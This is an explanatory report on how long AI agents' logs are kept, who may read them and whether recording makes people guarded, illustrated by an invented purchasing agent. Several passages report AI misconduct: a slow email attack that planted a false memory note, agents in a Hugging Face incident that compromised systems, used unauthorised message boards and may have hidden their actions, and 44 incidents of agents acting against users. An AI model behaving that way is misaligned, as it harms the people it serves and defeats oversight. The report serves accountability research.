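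The duty to preserve logs covers only relevant material. Katten notes that in another ruling the court declined to punish the loss of chat logs because they had no bearing on the case. But a firm can't preserve just the relevant logs unless its software can isolate them. An article on Mondaq about AI record-keeping recommends testing this in advance, so that a dispute over one supplier doesn't force the firm to suspend all deletion.

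### Cars and share trading

Regulators have already chosen retention periods for other automatic records. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can steer and brake within a lane while the driver attends to something else. Each car must have a data storage system that records when the automated system switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, detected a collision or had a serious failure. Each entry includes the date and the time to within a second.

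The amount of data is tiny. A note in the regulation suggests room for 2,500 timestamped entries, which it equates to about six months of use. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The regulation leaves access to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires whoever holds the data to delete it after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

This works because the regulators mainly wanted to know whether the person or the car was driving. The storage system can show that without any camera images. It usually can't show why the car braked, so investigators need other records for that. An equally small log for the purchasing agent, listing only payments, approvals and changes to bank details, usually wouldn't show why the agent acted either.

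SEC rules require US stock exchanges to keep the data in the Consolidated Audit Trail searchable for at least five years. The trail records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012, two years after the "flash crash", in which share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

In 2016, the central system was expected to cost roughly $37 million to $55 million a year to run. Its 2025 budget was around $250 million. Cloud computing is the largest expense, because the system must take in hundreds of billions of events on a busy day and link them into a history of each order. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing the costs, partly because the agency had relied on its 2016 economic analysis.

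The regulators also reduced the personal data they collect. The original plan required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. In March 2020 the SEC dropped Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth, after brokers and politicians warned that a single database would become an irresistible target. In February 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting names, addresses and years of birth for most individual customers. Investigators can still use a code to follow one person's trades, and they can ask the broker whose code it is.

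An operator could divide an agent's log in the same way. The long-term record would refer to "employee 14" and "supplier 203", and the operator would keep the list of names separately, with tighter limits on access. The records would still count as personal data in Europe, but a thief who took only the log would learn much less. Agent logs also would not need one national database, which made the trading system so expensive and attractive to thieves.

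### Different periods for different parts

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They would keep logs for longer from the start where agents handle riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases. The furniture maker could combine this with a smaller record that lasts longer:

| Part of the log | Illustrative period |
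|---|---|
| Full text of emails, prompts and reasoning | Six months |
| Tool calls, amounts, account numbers, approvals, software versions, fingerprints of the deleted text | Two years |
| Source of anything still in the agent's memory | As long as the agent can use it, plus six months |
| Everything connected with a dispute or suspected incident | Until the matter ends |

On the earlier assumptions, 12% of cases would come to light after the full text had been deleted, and 3% after the smaller record had been deleted too. In the 9% in between, investigators could establish what the agent did and under whose authority, but would have to look elsewhere for the reason. The original email might still be in the mailbox, for example, and they could check it against its fingerprint.

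Under the rule on memory, the firm would still have had the January emails from the slow attack in September, because the agent was still using the note they had created. Keeping such sources takes little storage, since agents save far less than they read, but the software has to record where each saved item came from.

The smaller record should contain fixed fields rather than a summary written by a model, because the original log would be gone by the time anyone questioned the summary. Fixed fields can still miss needed information, since the firm has to choose them before it knows what will go wrong.

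Sampling is a poor way to save space here. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network engineers coped with rising traffic by logging, for example, one data packet in every thousand. That works for measuring traffic, but at the same rate the furniture maker would have a 99.9% chance of missing the one payment that mattered. It could reasonably sample the reasoning behind routine tasks, such as sorting newsletters, but it should log every payment.

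An automatic freeze helps because people are slow to think of deletion schedules in a crisis. The software could suspend deletion when the bank queries a payment, a supplier complains or a monitor raises an alert. The freeze would need to cover more than the run in question. After the timber supplier's call, the firm would want the logs from every run that had read or changed that supplier's entry, along with the related memory.

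A freeze can't recover deleted text, so it doesn't help if nobody notices a harm until after the deletion. An oversensitive trigger, on the other hand, would preserve too much. If 2% of the purchasing agent's runs triggered a freeze, the firm would hold an extra 200 runs a year, which is manageable. If every changed phone number triggered one, the firm would keep so many runs past six months that the limit would have little effect. Someone therefore has to review each freeze after a few weeks and either give a reason for keeping it or let the deletion go ahead.

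## Who should be allowed to read the logs?

Whoever reviews a freeze has to open the log, and may come across the colleague's sick note while looking for the forged email. The vendor will also want to read the log to find the fault, the timber supplier will want to know where its money went, and both may end up in court. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that one trace rarely suits so many readers, because a full one can expose private or proprietary material and a summary can omit what somebody needs to challenge a decision. The paper recommends a separate view for each kind of reader, with every view tied to the same underlying record.

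For an agent like the furniture maker's, the views might divide like this:

| Reader | Legal route | Needs to see | Should not see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own records; contract with the vendor | The whole run, after something goes wrong | Staff's private messages | Surveillance of employees |
| Developer | Contract with the operator | The faulty run, versions and settings | The rest of the mailbox | It may be looking for its own fault |
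| Outside auditor | Contract with the firm it examines | Samples it draws itself, and a way to test for gaps | Live passwords and tokens | It depends on the firm for access |
| Regulator | AI Act, data-protection law, rules for particular industries | Records that bear on a suspected breach | Unrelated business | Requests that are too broad |
| Affected person | GDPR, if the data concern a human being | What the agent did to them, and why | Other people's data | Too little detail to challenge anything |
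| Opposing party in court | Disclosure ordered by the court | Evidence relevant to the claim | Legal advice | The other side may hold the only copy |
| Public | Freedom-of-information laws, for public bodies | How officials use AI, and how often it fails | Personal data, attack methods | Exposure of bystanders |

### The operator and the developer

The furniture maker needs to read its own agent's log, and if the vendor hosts the agent, the firm should secure that right in the contract. Deciding which of the sixty staff may open the log is harder, because it also records what the clerk did, including the hour the clerk wrote each instruction.

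In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a sales engineer whose employer had read his instant messages, including some to his fiancée, and then dismissed him. The firm had banned private use of its computers, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the firm had warned him beforehand that it might read the content of his messages. The furniture maker would be wise to tell its staff what the log contains. It could let engineers see tool calls by default and require a second person's approval before anyone opens the full text.

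A vendor that hosts the agent usually handles personal data on the furniture maker's behalf, and the GDPR then requires it to follow the furniture maker's instructions. To diagnose the fraud, the vendor's engineers need the Monday and Wednesday sessions and the settings in force at the time, but not the rest of the mailbox. The furniture maker could export those two sessions, send the vendor a copy, and keep one in case the vendor later disputes what they contained.

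### Regulators

Article 21 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority obtain a high-risk system's logs from its developer. The authority must give reasons for its request, and the developer need only hand over logs it controls. Operators have a looser duty under Article 26 to cooperate with the authorities. Under Article 78, authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

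An authority that suspects a recruitment agent of marking down older applicants might ask for six months of decisions, with the applications, the software versions and any human approvals. Article 77 also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, request documentation kept under the Act. If that isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test of the system.

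Article 21 doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, which is almost certainly not high-risk. A data-protection authority could still demand the agent's log under Article 58 of the GDPR while investigating how the firm handles personal data, and police could seek it in a fraud inquiry. In the United States, the SEC can inspect the records that brokers must keep.

Confidentiality rules limit who an authority may share a log with, but neither those rules nor Article 21 prevents the authority from using the log to fine the firm that supplied it.

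### The person in the log

The leading European case on access to log data began at a Finnish bank, Pankki S. An employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had opened his customer file several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had opened the file, when and why. The bank explained that its internal auditors had been checking a possible conflict of interest, but it refused to name the auditors.

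In June 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in case C-579/21, that the GDPR entitled a bank customer to the dates and purposes of searches of his data. It did not entitle him to the names of employees who had acted under the bank's authority and on its instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the bank would have to take account of the employees' own rights.

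The colleague with the sick note could use this ruling to ask when and why people at the furniture maker had opened that part of the agent's log. The firm couldn't answer unless it also recorded who read the log.

An agent's identity probably deserves less protection than an employee's, since software has no privacy. A firm could tell a job applicant that its recruitment agent opened her file on 4 March, and this would expose no one. But if the agent works through a clerk's login, the same log entry may identify the clerk.

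The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, which is less than a copy of the log. In another 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that the copy must be faithful and intelligible, and that this may require including extracts from documents if the data make no sense without them. For example, a log entry that reads "Applicant 31: rejected" would be hard to understand without the step that led to the rejection.

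People have a stronger claim when software makes the decision. In February 2025, the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. If the credit agency argued that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or data-protection authority, which would decide how much to disclose. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the operator for many significant decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

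None of these rights would help the timber supplier if it is a company, because the GDPR protects only human beings. It would have to rely on the furniture maker's goodwill, a contract or a lawsuit, even though it needs only a few lines showing what happened to its payment, on whose authority, and whom to contact for a correction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers and other documents and found a clearly visible way for people to challenge an agent's action in only one.

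### Opponents in court

If the supplier sued in the United States, it could use discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute. OpenAI had to produce the 20 million conversations this way. Courts in continental Europe generally order much narrower disclosure.

Legal privilege exempts confidential communications with a lawyer and material prepared for a lawsuit from disclosure. It is unlikely to cover an activity log that a firm keeps in the ordinary course of business. The law is less settled on whether it covers what people write to an AI system about a dispute.

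In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges used Anthropic's Claude to work through his possible defence and later sent the results to his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that prosecutors could use the documents. Claude was not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass conversations to others, including the government. The lawyers hadn't asked their client to do this work, and sending it to them afterwards did not make it privileged. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if they had asked.

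In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge treated the material as work prepared for litigation, even though no lawyer had asked her to use the tool. He reasoned that typing something into a software tool was not the same as disclosing it to an opponent. The decisions rest partly on different protections, and neither binds other courts.

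Suppose that, after the supplier's call, the clerk asks the purchasing agent, "Did we ignore warnings about this account?" Under Rakoff's reasoning, the exchange would probably not be privileged. It would be more likely to be privileged if the firm's lawyer had told the clerk to ask. Either way, the original log would remain open to disclosure, because privilege covers communications and preparatory work but not the underlying facts.

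Hiring a lawyer to supervise an investigation doesn't always keep the findings private. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

All of this assumes that the log can be obtained. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the defendant held the only complete copy of the crucial record. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Within about three minutes the car had sent its crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

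Tesla said during the case that it did not have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs then found traces on the car's computer showing that Tesla's servers had received it, and the company located it. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden evidence. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The award was for claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, not for the missing data.

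The plaintiffs had a physical computer and could afford to hire someone to examine it. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers may leave nothing comparable. If the vendor then claimed to have no log, the timber supplier would have to believe it unless a witness held a fingerprint showing that a log had existed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with this imbalance for some claims. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But people can claim under the directive only for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so the furniture maker's €8,400 isn't covered.

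### Requests for officials' conversations

The public can use the law to obtain some AI records that public bodies hold. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department released only the conversations he had held in his official capacity.

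Nate Sanford, a reporter in Washington State, used the state's Public Records Act to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Officials had used the chatbot for work such as drafting policy documents and replies to residents. Sanford later reported that a Bellingham employee had asked it for contract requirements that would exclude a particular bidder. A losing bidder would have had trouble proving this from the finished requirements alone.

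These were conversations between an official and a chatbot. A city's agent that answered residents' emails would also log the emails, including anything residents had written about their debts or illnesses. A British department may refuse a request for information if finding and extracting it would cost more than £600, or about 24 hours of staff time. Redaction doesn't count towards that limit, though a department can reject a request as vexatious if the burden would be extreme. One run of the size assumed for the purchasing agent would take more than eleven hours just to read, so a request for "all logs from May" would probably fail. A request for the agent's instructions and its refusals might succeed. Officials may also write less frankly if they expect the logs to be published.

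### Auditors inside AI companies

Freedom-of-information laws don't cover private developers, so the public learns about their agents mostly from what the companies disclose and what outside auditors are allowed to read and publish.

Wijk and colleagues described the terms of their investigation in unusual detail. On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, under way since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

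They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset, though they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits for their analysis.

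OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they had marked. One marked redaction covered details of how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

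Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the investigators worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment when they drafted and redacted the report. Readers can see marked redactions, but they can't tell whether the investigators softened any wording for the same reason.

The terms were narrower than METR wanted. METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked for the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. In six days at OpenAI, METR got transcripts and interviews, but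 not access to the main model or the training data.

On 14 October METR made a broader proposal for assessing developers' models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR would ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee who studies similar questions.

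By then both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that it had begun admitting them. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

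Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. Those in its lowest tier do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some material from the public because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as a way for the company to be accountable despite this.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's proposal. Another assessor, Apollo Research, has six people on the work for four months, and OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview. Apollo can publish what it learns from these interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms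 it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of the access OpenAI promised in September. He notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the METR and Redwood report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. He says all three criticised the new terms. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

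The weakest commitment is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September. One of its four measures is independent evaluation, but the accord does not specify how evaluators should do the work. At a Senate hearing the day after the signing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

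| Arrangement | What outsiders can read | Who sets the scope | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Transcripts and data that OpenAI supplies | Agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Everything except what OpenAI redacts |
| METR's proposal, October | Ideally, what an employee doing similar work could read | A broad survey of misaligned behaviour | Timely findings, with limits and redactions disclosed |
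| METR at Anthropic, October | Roughly what internal risk teams can read, with some exclusions | Covers risks, incidents and practices | Findings without a veto; METR can dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four agreed claims about covert subversion | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| White House accord, September | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

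METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to METR's own proposal, but it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Excluding customer data protects the furniture maker's mailbox but makes these evaluators unlikely to investigate the furniture maker's loss, so an operator who wants an outside auditor still has to hire one. The evaluators can study agents that the developer runs itself and the systems that monitor those agents.

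The evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR refuses payment, which avoids part of the problem, but it still needs to be invited back. A law that gave auditors access after a serious incident would remove the pressure to secure another invitation.

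### Publishing the log, or parts of it

Full publication would let anyone check an investigator's conclusions, which would be useful when AI has done most of the reading. It would also expose private documents, such as sick notes. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contain stolen credentials and working intrusion methods, and nobody can take back a log once others have copied it. Developers could more safely publish complete logs of test tasks that involve no real people and no usable attack.

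Redacted extracts avoid much of this harm, but their value depends on who selects them. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, for example, left out most of the relevant activity. Someone independent therefore needs to see the original. In the Austrian credit case, a court or authority reads it and decides what to disclose. Under Anthropic's terms, METR can object to a redaction but can't reveal what it covers, so the public may learn that the two organisations disagree without being able to read the disputed passage.

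Supervised access lets an outsider read the original logs without taking them away. American courts often handle source code this way, with the opposing side's expert reading it on a computer that has no internet connection. Reuters reports that the AI labs discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks of trade secrets, but staff would probably speak less freely in front of a colleague. A supervisor appointed by the court or regulator could better protect both trade secrets and candor.

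Aggregate statistics reveal the least about individuals, though in a firm of sixty people even "one email about an illness" may identify somebody. They are also easy to misread. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents inside four large developers, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Readers can tell from that count that the problem extends beyond one attack, but they can't use it to compare companies without knowing how many tasks each company's agents performed and how hard each company looked for failures.

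An auditor with supervised access can check a published figure without publishing the records behind it. If the furniture maker claims that fewer than 1% of its agent's 10,000 yearly runs broke the rule on changing bank details, the auditor can pick 300 runs at random and read the short record of tool calls and approvals for each. At two minutes per run, this takes ten hours. If 1% of runs had broken the rule, a sample of 300 would contain no violations only about 5% of the time, so a sample without violations is fairly good evidence for the claim, provided the log is complete.

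The same sample would have only a 3% chance of including any particular run, such as the one that sent the timber supplier's money to a stranger, so the supplier would still need its own extract.

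## Do people become more guarded when they are recorded?

The furniture maker's clerk may write less in an instruction to the agent when thinking of everyone who could later read it. The clerk may also write it more carefully, because somebody might check. Economists have modelled both reactions, and researchers have looked for them in a central bank, a factory, government offices and doctors' practices, though none of the people they studied were running AI agents.

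### When seeing the decision makes it worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that knowing how an expert employee's decision turned out helps the employer, but that seeing the decision itself can harm the employer. An employee whose decisions are visible may ignore useful private knowledge and do whatever people expect a capable person to do.

Suppose clerks at a large firm check doubtful payment requests, half of them forgeries. Half the clerks are skilled, but neither they nor their manager know which ones. A skilled clerk recognises every forgery but can only guess about genuine requests that look odd. An unskilled clerk guesses every time. The office is invented, but the probabilities are those of Prat's own example. For 800 requests, the clerks' hunches would be:

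| Requests | Clerk thinks "forged" | Clerk thinks "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 forged, skilled clerk | 200 | 0 |
| 200 genuine, skilled clerk | 100 | 100 |
| 200 forged, unskilled clerk | 100 | 100 |
| 200 genuine, unskilled clerk | 100 | 100 |

If all the clerks follow their hunches, they get 500 of the 800 right, or 62.5%.

Now suppose the manager learns only whether each decision was right. Skilled clerks made 300 of the 500 right decisions but only 100 of the 300 wrong ones, so a clerk who wants to look skilled should follow the hunch, because that gives the best chance of being right.

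A log that also shows whether the clerk blocked or paid each request changes the incentive. If clerks still followed their hunches, two-thirds of those who blocked a forgery would be skilled, and none of those who paid one would be. When the request turned out to be genuine, half the clerks would be skilled, whether they had blocked it or paid it. Blocking can therefore improve a clerk's reputation but never damage it, so clerks who care about their reputation will block everything, including requests they believe are genuine. The firm then gets only 400 decisions right, and the manager can't tell who is skilled because all the clerks behave alike.

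This result depends on skilled clerks being better at recognising one kind of request than the other. Prat calculates that if they also recognised at least three-quarters of the genuine requests, they could follow their hunches without hurting their reputations, and the manager would gain from seeing the decisions. The example also assumes that clerks care only about their reputation and know nothing about their own ability. Prat reports that people who know something about their ability have less reason to conform, though the main results still hold.

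Seeing decisions does the most harm before anyone knows how they turned out, because only the risk of being proved wrong deters a clerk from conforming. Prat therefore expects sensible institutions to keep a decision private until its consequences are visible. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have carried it out.

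There is an older opposing argument that people prepare better and work harder when others can judge them. It is hard to settle by theory whether this effect outweighs the pressure to conform.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that their words would be published.

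Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage tested this on meetings from 1989 to 1997. They found that members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate less often after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy. Members' formal votes, which the Fed had always published, did not change.

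Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, measured the conversation in meetings over the same years. They followed the 19 members serving when the news broke and separated two parts of each meeting: the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, and the discussion of policy, in which they have to react to the chairman's proposal. The table shows the average change per member after November 1993.

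| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10% (borderline) | Up 30% |
| Statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members gave longer and better-documented speeches, and they conversed less in the policy discussion. Some of the change may have other causes. The economy was different after 1993, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections.

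To get round this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with members who had about 20 more years at the Fed, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build. In the policy discussion, newcomers' questions fell by an extra 52% of the earlier average, and their statements by an extra 34%. They also became slightly less likely than the veterans to disagree with Greenspan. But in the discussion of the economy, they cited more data and raised a wider range of topics.

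The topics that newcomers raised also became a better predictor of what others, including Greenspan, would discuss later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. That is reasonable, but more influence over what a meeting discusses does not necessarily mean better decisions on interest rates.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate how publication affected the committee's decisions. Under secrecy, the Washington-based governors disagreed with the chair about 29% of the time. After 1993 this fell by about ten percentage points, and the regional bank presidents' rate fell by about four. Yet the paper's model of the committee suggests that publication made members' recommendations more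 accurate overall, with gains in recessions and losses in booms. Members seem to have suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and impartial. If so, some of the lost dissent was bias the committee could do without. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what members wanted and what the right policy was.

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that publication had much effect. They argue that disagreement with Greenspan was already low, that the measured fall was small, and that new, more moderate members had joined. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for phrases used to give reasons. The share of sentences with such phrases rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. Once they controlled for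 who was chairman, publication had no significant effect. Because their measure covers only what members said, it would miss objections that members chose not to raise.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that members talked differently once they expected others to read what they said, but much weaker evidence for Greenspan's fear that the committee would stop working properly.

### Curtains in a phone factory

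Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a huge mobile-phone factory in China where managers could see every production line. He placed Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, without telling their colleagues about the study. The students found that workers had invented faster ways to assemble phones but went back to the official method when a manager came near, because hiding an improvement was less trouble than explaining it.

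Bernstein then had curtains hung around four randomly chosen lines. Over the next five months, their output rose by 10–15% compared with the lines that stayed in view. Managers could no longer watch the workers behind the curtains but could still count the phones each line produced, which is close to what Prat's theory would recommend. Four lines is a small sample, and the workers may have responded partly to being singled out. Still, workers who felt watched were hiding useful knowledge from the people who wanted it.

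Software that records employees has weaker effects on average. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined 94 samples with 23,461 participants. They found that monitoring increased stress, and found no evidence that it improved performance. Attitudes were better where employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Siegel, König and Lazar, found small correlations between monitoring and stress (0.11) and between monitoring and harmful behaviour at work, such as loafing or sabotage (0.09).

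We can learn little about candour from these averages, because the studies mostly measured output, stress and attitudes. A monitored call-centre worker can answer just as many calls as before but stop telling anyone that the script is wrong.

### Officials and doctors

Britain's Freedom of Information Act came fully into force in 2005, and many ministers and senior officials predicted that civil servants would stop writing down frank advice. For *Does FOI Work?* (2010), Hazell, Worthy and Glover interviewed officials, examined requests and press coverage, and found little sign of a general chilling effect. Some officials wrote more cautiously, but others worried more about having no record to defend themselves with than about seeing one published.

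In 2012, former ministers and officials told the House of Commons Justice Committee they were sure that the Freedom of Information Act had made people less frank. The committee could not conclude with certainty that they were right. Interviews can't easily settle the question, because people may not admit to leaving things out and there is no record of what they chose not to write. Governments also had other reasons to avoid writing things down. In 2004, before the public could make requests under the Act, the Butler review of intelligence on Iraq had already criticised Tony Blair's government for making decisions informally.

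In a year-long trial at three US sites, 105 primary-care doctors let their patients read the notes from their visits online. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 3% and 36% of the doctors, depending on the site, said they had changed what they wrote, and up to 21% said they took longer to write it. Only 1–8% of the patients who answered the survey said the notes had confused, worried or offended them, and no doctor chose to stop at the end of the year.

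The doctors had volunteered, so they were probably more comfortable with the idea than most. Their answers also don't show whether the notes got worse. A doctor who changed "patient claims not to drink" to "patient says he does not drink" would report having changed their notes, though nothing of medical value was lost. So would a doctor who suspected a drinking problem and left it out, even though the next doctor needs that information.

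### Why the results differ

| Setting | What readers could see | Who they were, and when they could read or watch | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Every word of the debate | Anyone, after five years | More preparation, less back-and-forth |
| Phone factory | How people worked | Their managers, immediately | Workers hid better methods |
| British government | Documents that someone requested, with exemptions | Anyone, usually within weeks | Little general chilling found |
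| US doctors | Notes on a visit | The patient, soon afterwards | Some changed their wording or content |

How guarded people become seems to depend a great deal on how much power the reader has over them. A factory manager can reprimand a worker on the spot, while a patient rarely has much say in a doctor's career. The pattern at the Fed also fits, as the members with the least established reputations changed most.

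Delaying publication probably helps people stay candid. Gardner and Woolley think five years was enough to protect the Fed's debates. But British officials could face a request within weeks of writing something and still showed little general change, so delay can't be the whole explanation. Most of their documents never attract a request, and the Act has exemptions for policy advice and frank internal discussion, so writing something down carried little risk for most of them.

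The effect also depends on whether the record captures a finished decision or the thinking that led to it. The Fed had always published members' votes, and the votes didn't change. Prepared speeches got better, and most of the harm was to improvised debate, where people ask basic questions and try out ideas they may soon drop. Actions can suffer too, as they did in the factory, but the workers there had broken an official rule and would have had to justify it.

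These settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison can suggest explanations but can't prove them.

### Instructions, approvals and reviews

No published study appears to measure whether people write differently to an AI agent, or approve different actions, once they know somebody may read its log.

The closest evidence may come from people using other computer systems. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles and found that views fell by about 20% after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Those readers feared the government, while an office worker using an AI agent is more likely to fear a manager, but the study suggests that people can become cautious on a computer when they think about who may see what they do.

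A company could test this directly and fairly cheaply. It could split its staff at random into two groups, let only fault investigators read one group's instructions to AI agents, and let both investigators and line managers read the other group's. It would tell each group which rule applied. After three months, researchers could compare how often each group mentioned a mistake, a doubt or a near miss. Counting words alone would not be enough, since the Fed's members spoke more words in the policy discussion after 1993 but asked fewer questions.

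Until somebody studies this directly, predictions rest on analogies. An instruction to an agent often mixes a decision with thinking aloud. "Pay invoices under €10,000" is a decision, and a clerk who expects someone to read the log may well write it more carefully, perhaps adding that the agent must not change bank details. The clerk could easily leave out an aside about having paid the supplier late, so the likely result is better instructions with less context. Limiting who can open the full text would reduce this loss only if staff trusted the limit, and a single manager who browsed the log out of curiosity could destroy that trust.

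Approval notes come closest to Prat's model. Suppose the agent has to ask the clerk before it changes a supplier's account number. The clerk can look careful by refusing everything if the owner reads the approvals every evening and admires caution, or look efficient by approving everything if the owner mainly complains about late payments. In both cases the log shows a human decision on every request, even though the clerk hasn't considered whether any of the changes should be made.

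The firm still needs the approvals in the log, but the owner could wait to assess the clerk until suppliers have confirmed which payments arrived. The owner could then look at genuine changes the clerk refused as well as changes the clerk wrongly approved. In the meantime, an automatic check could hold suspicious payments without assessing anyone.

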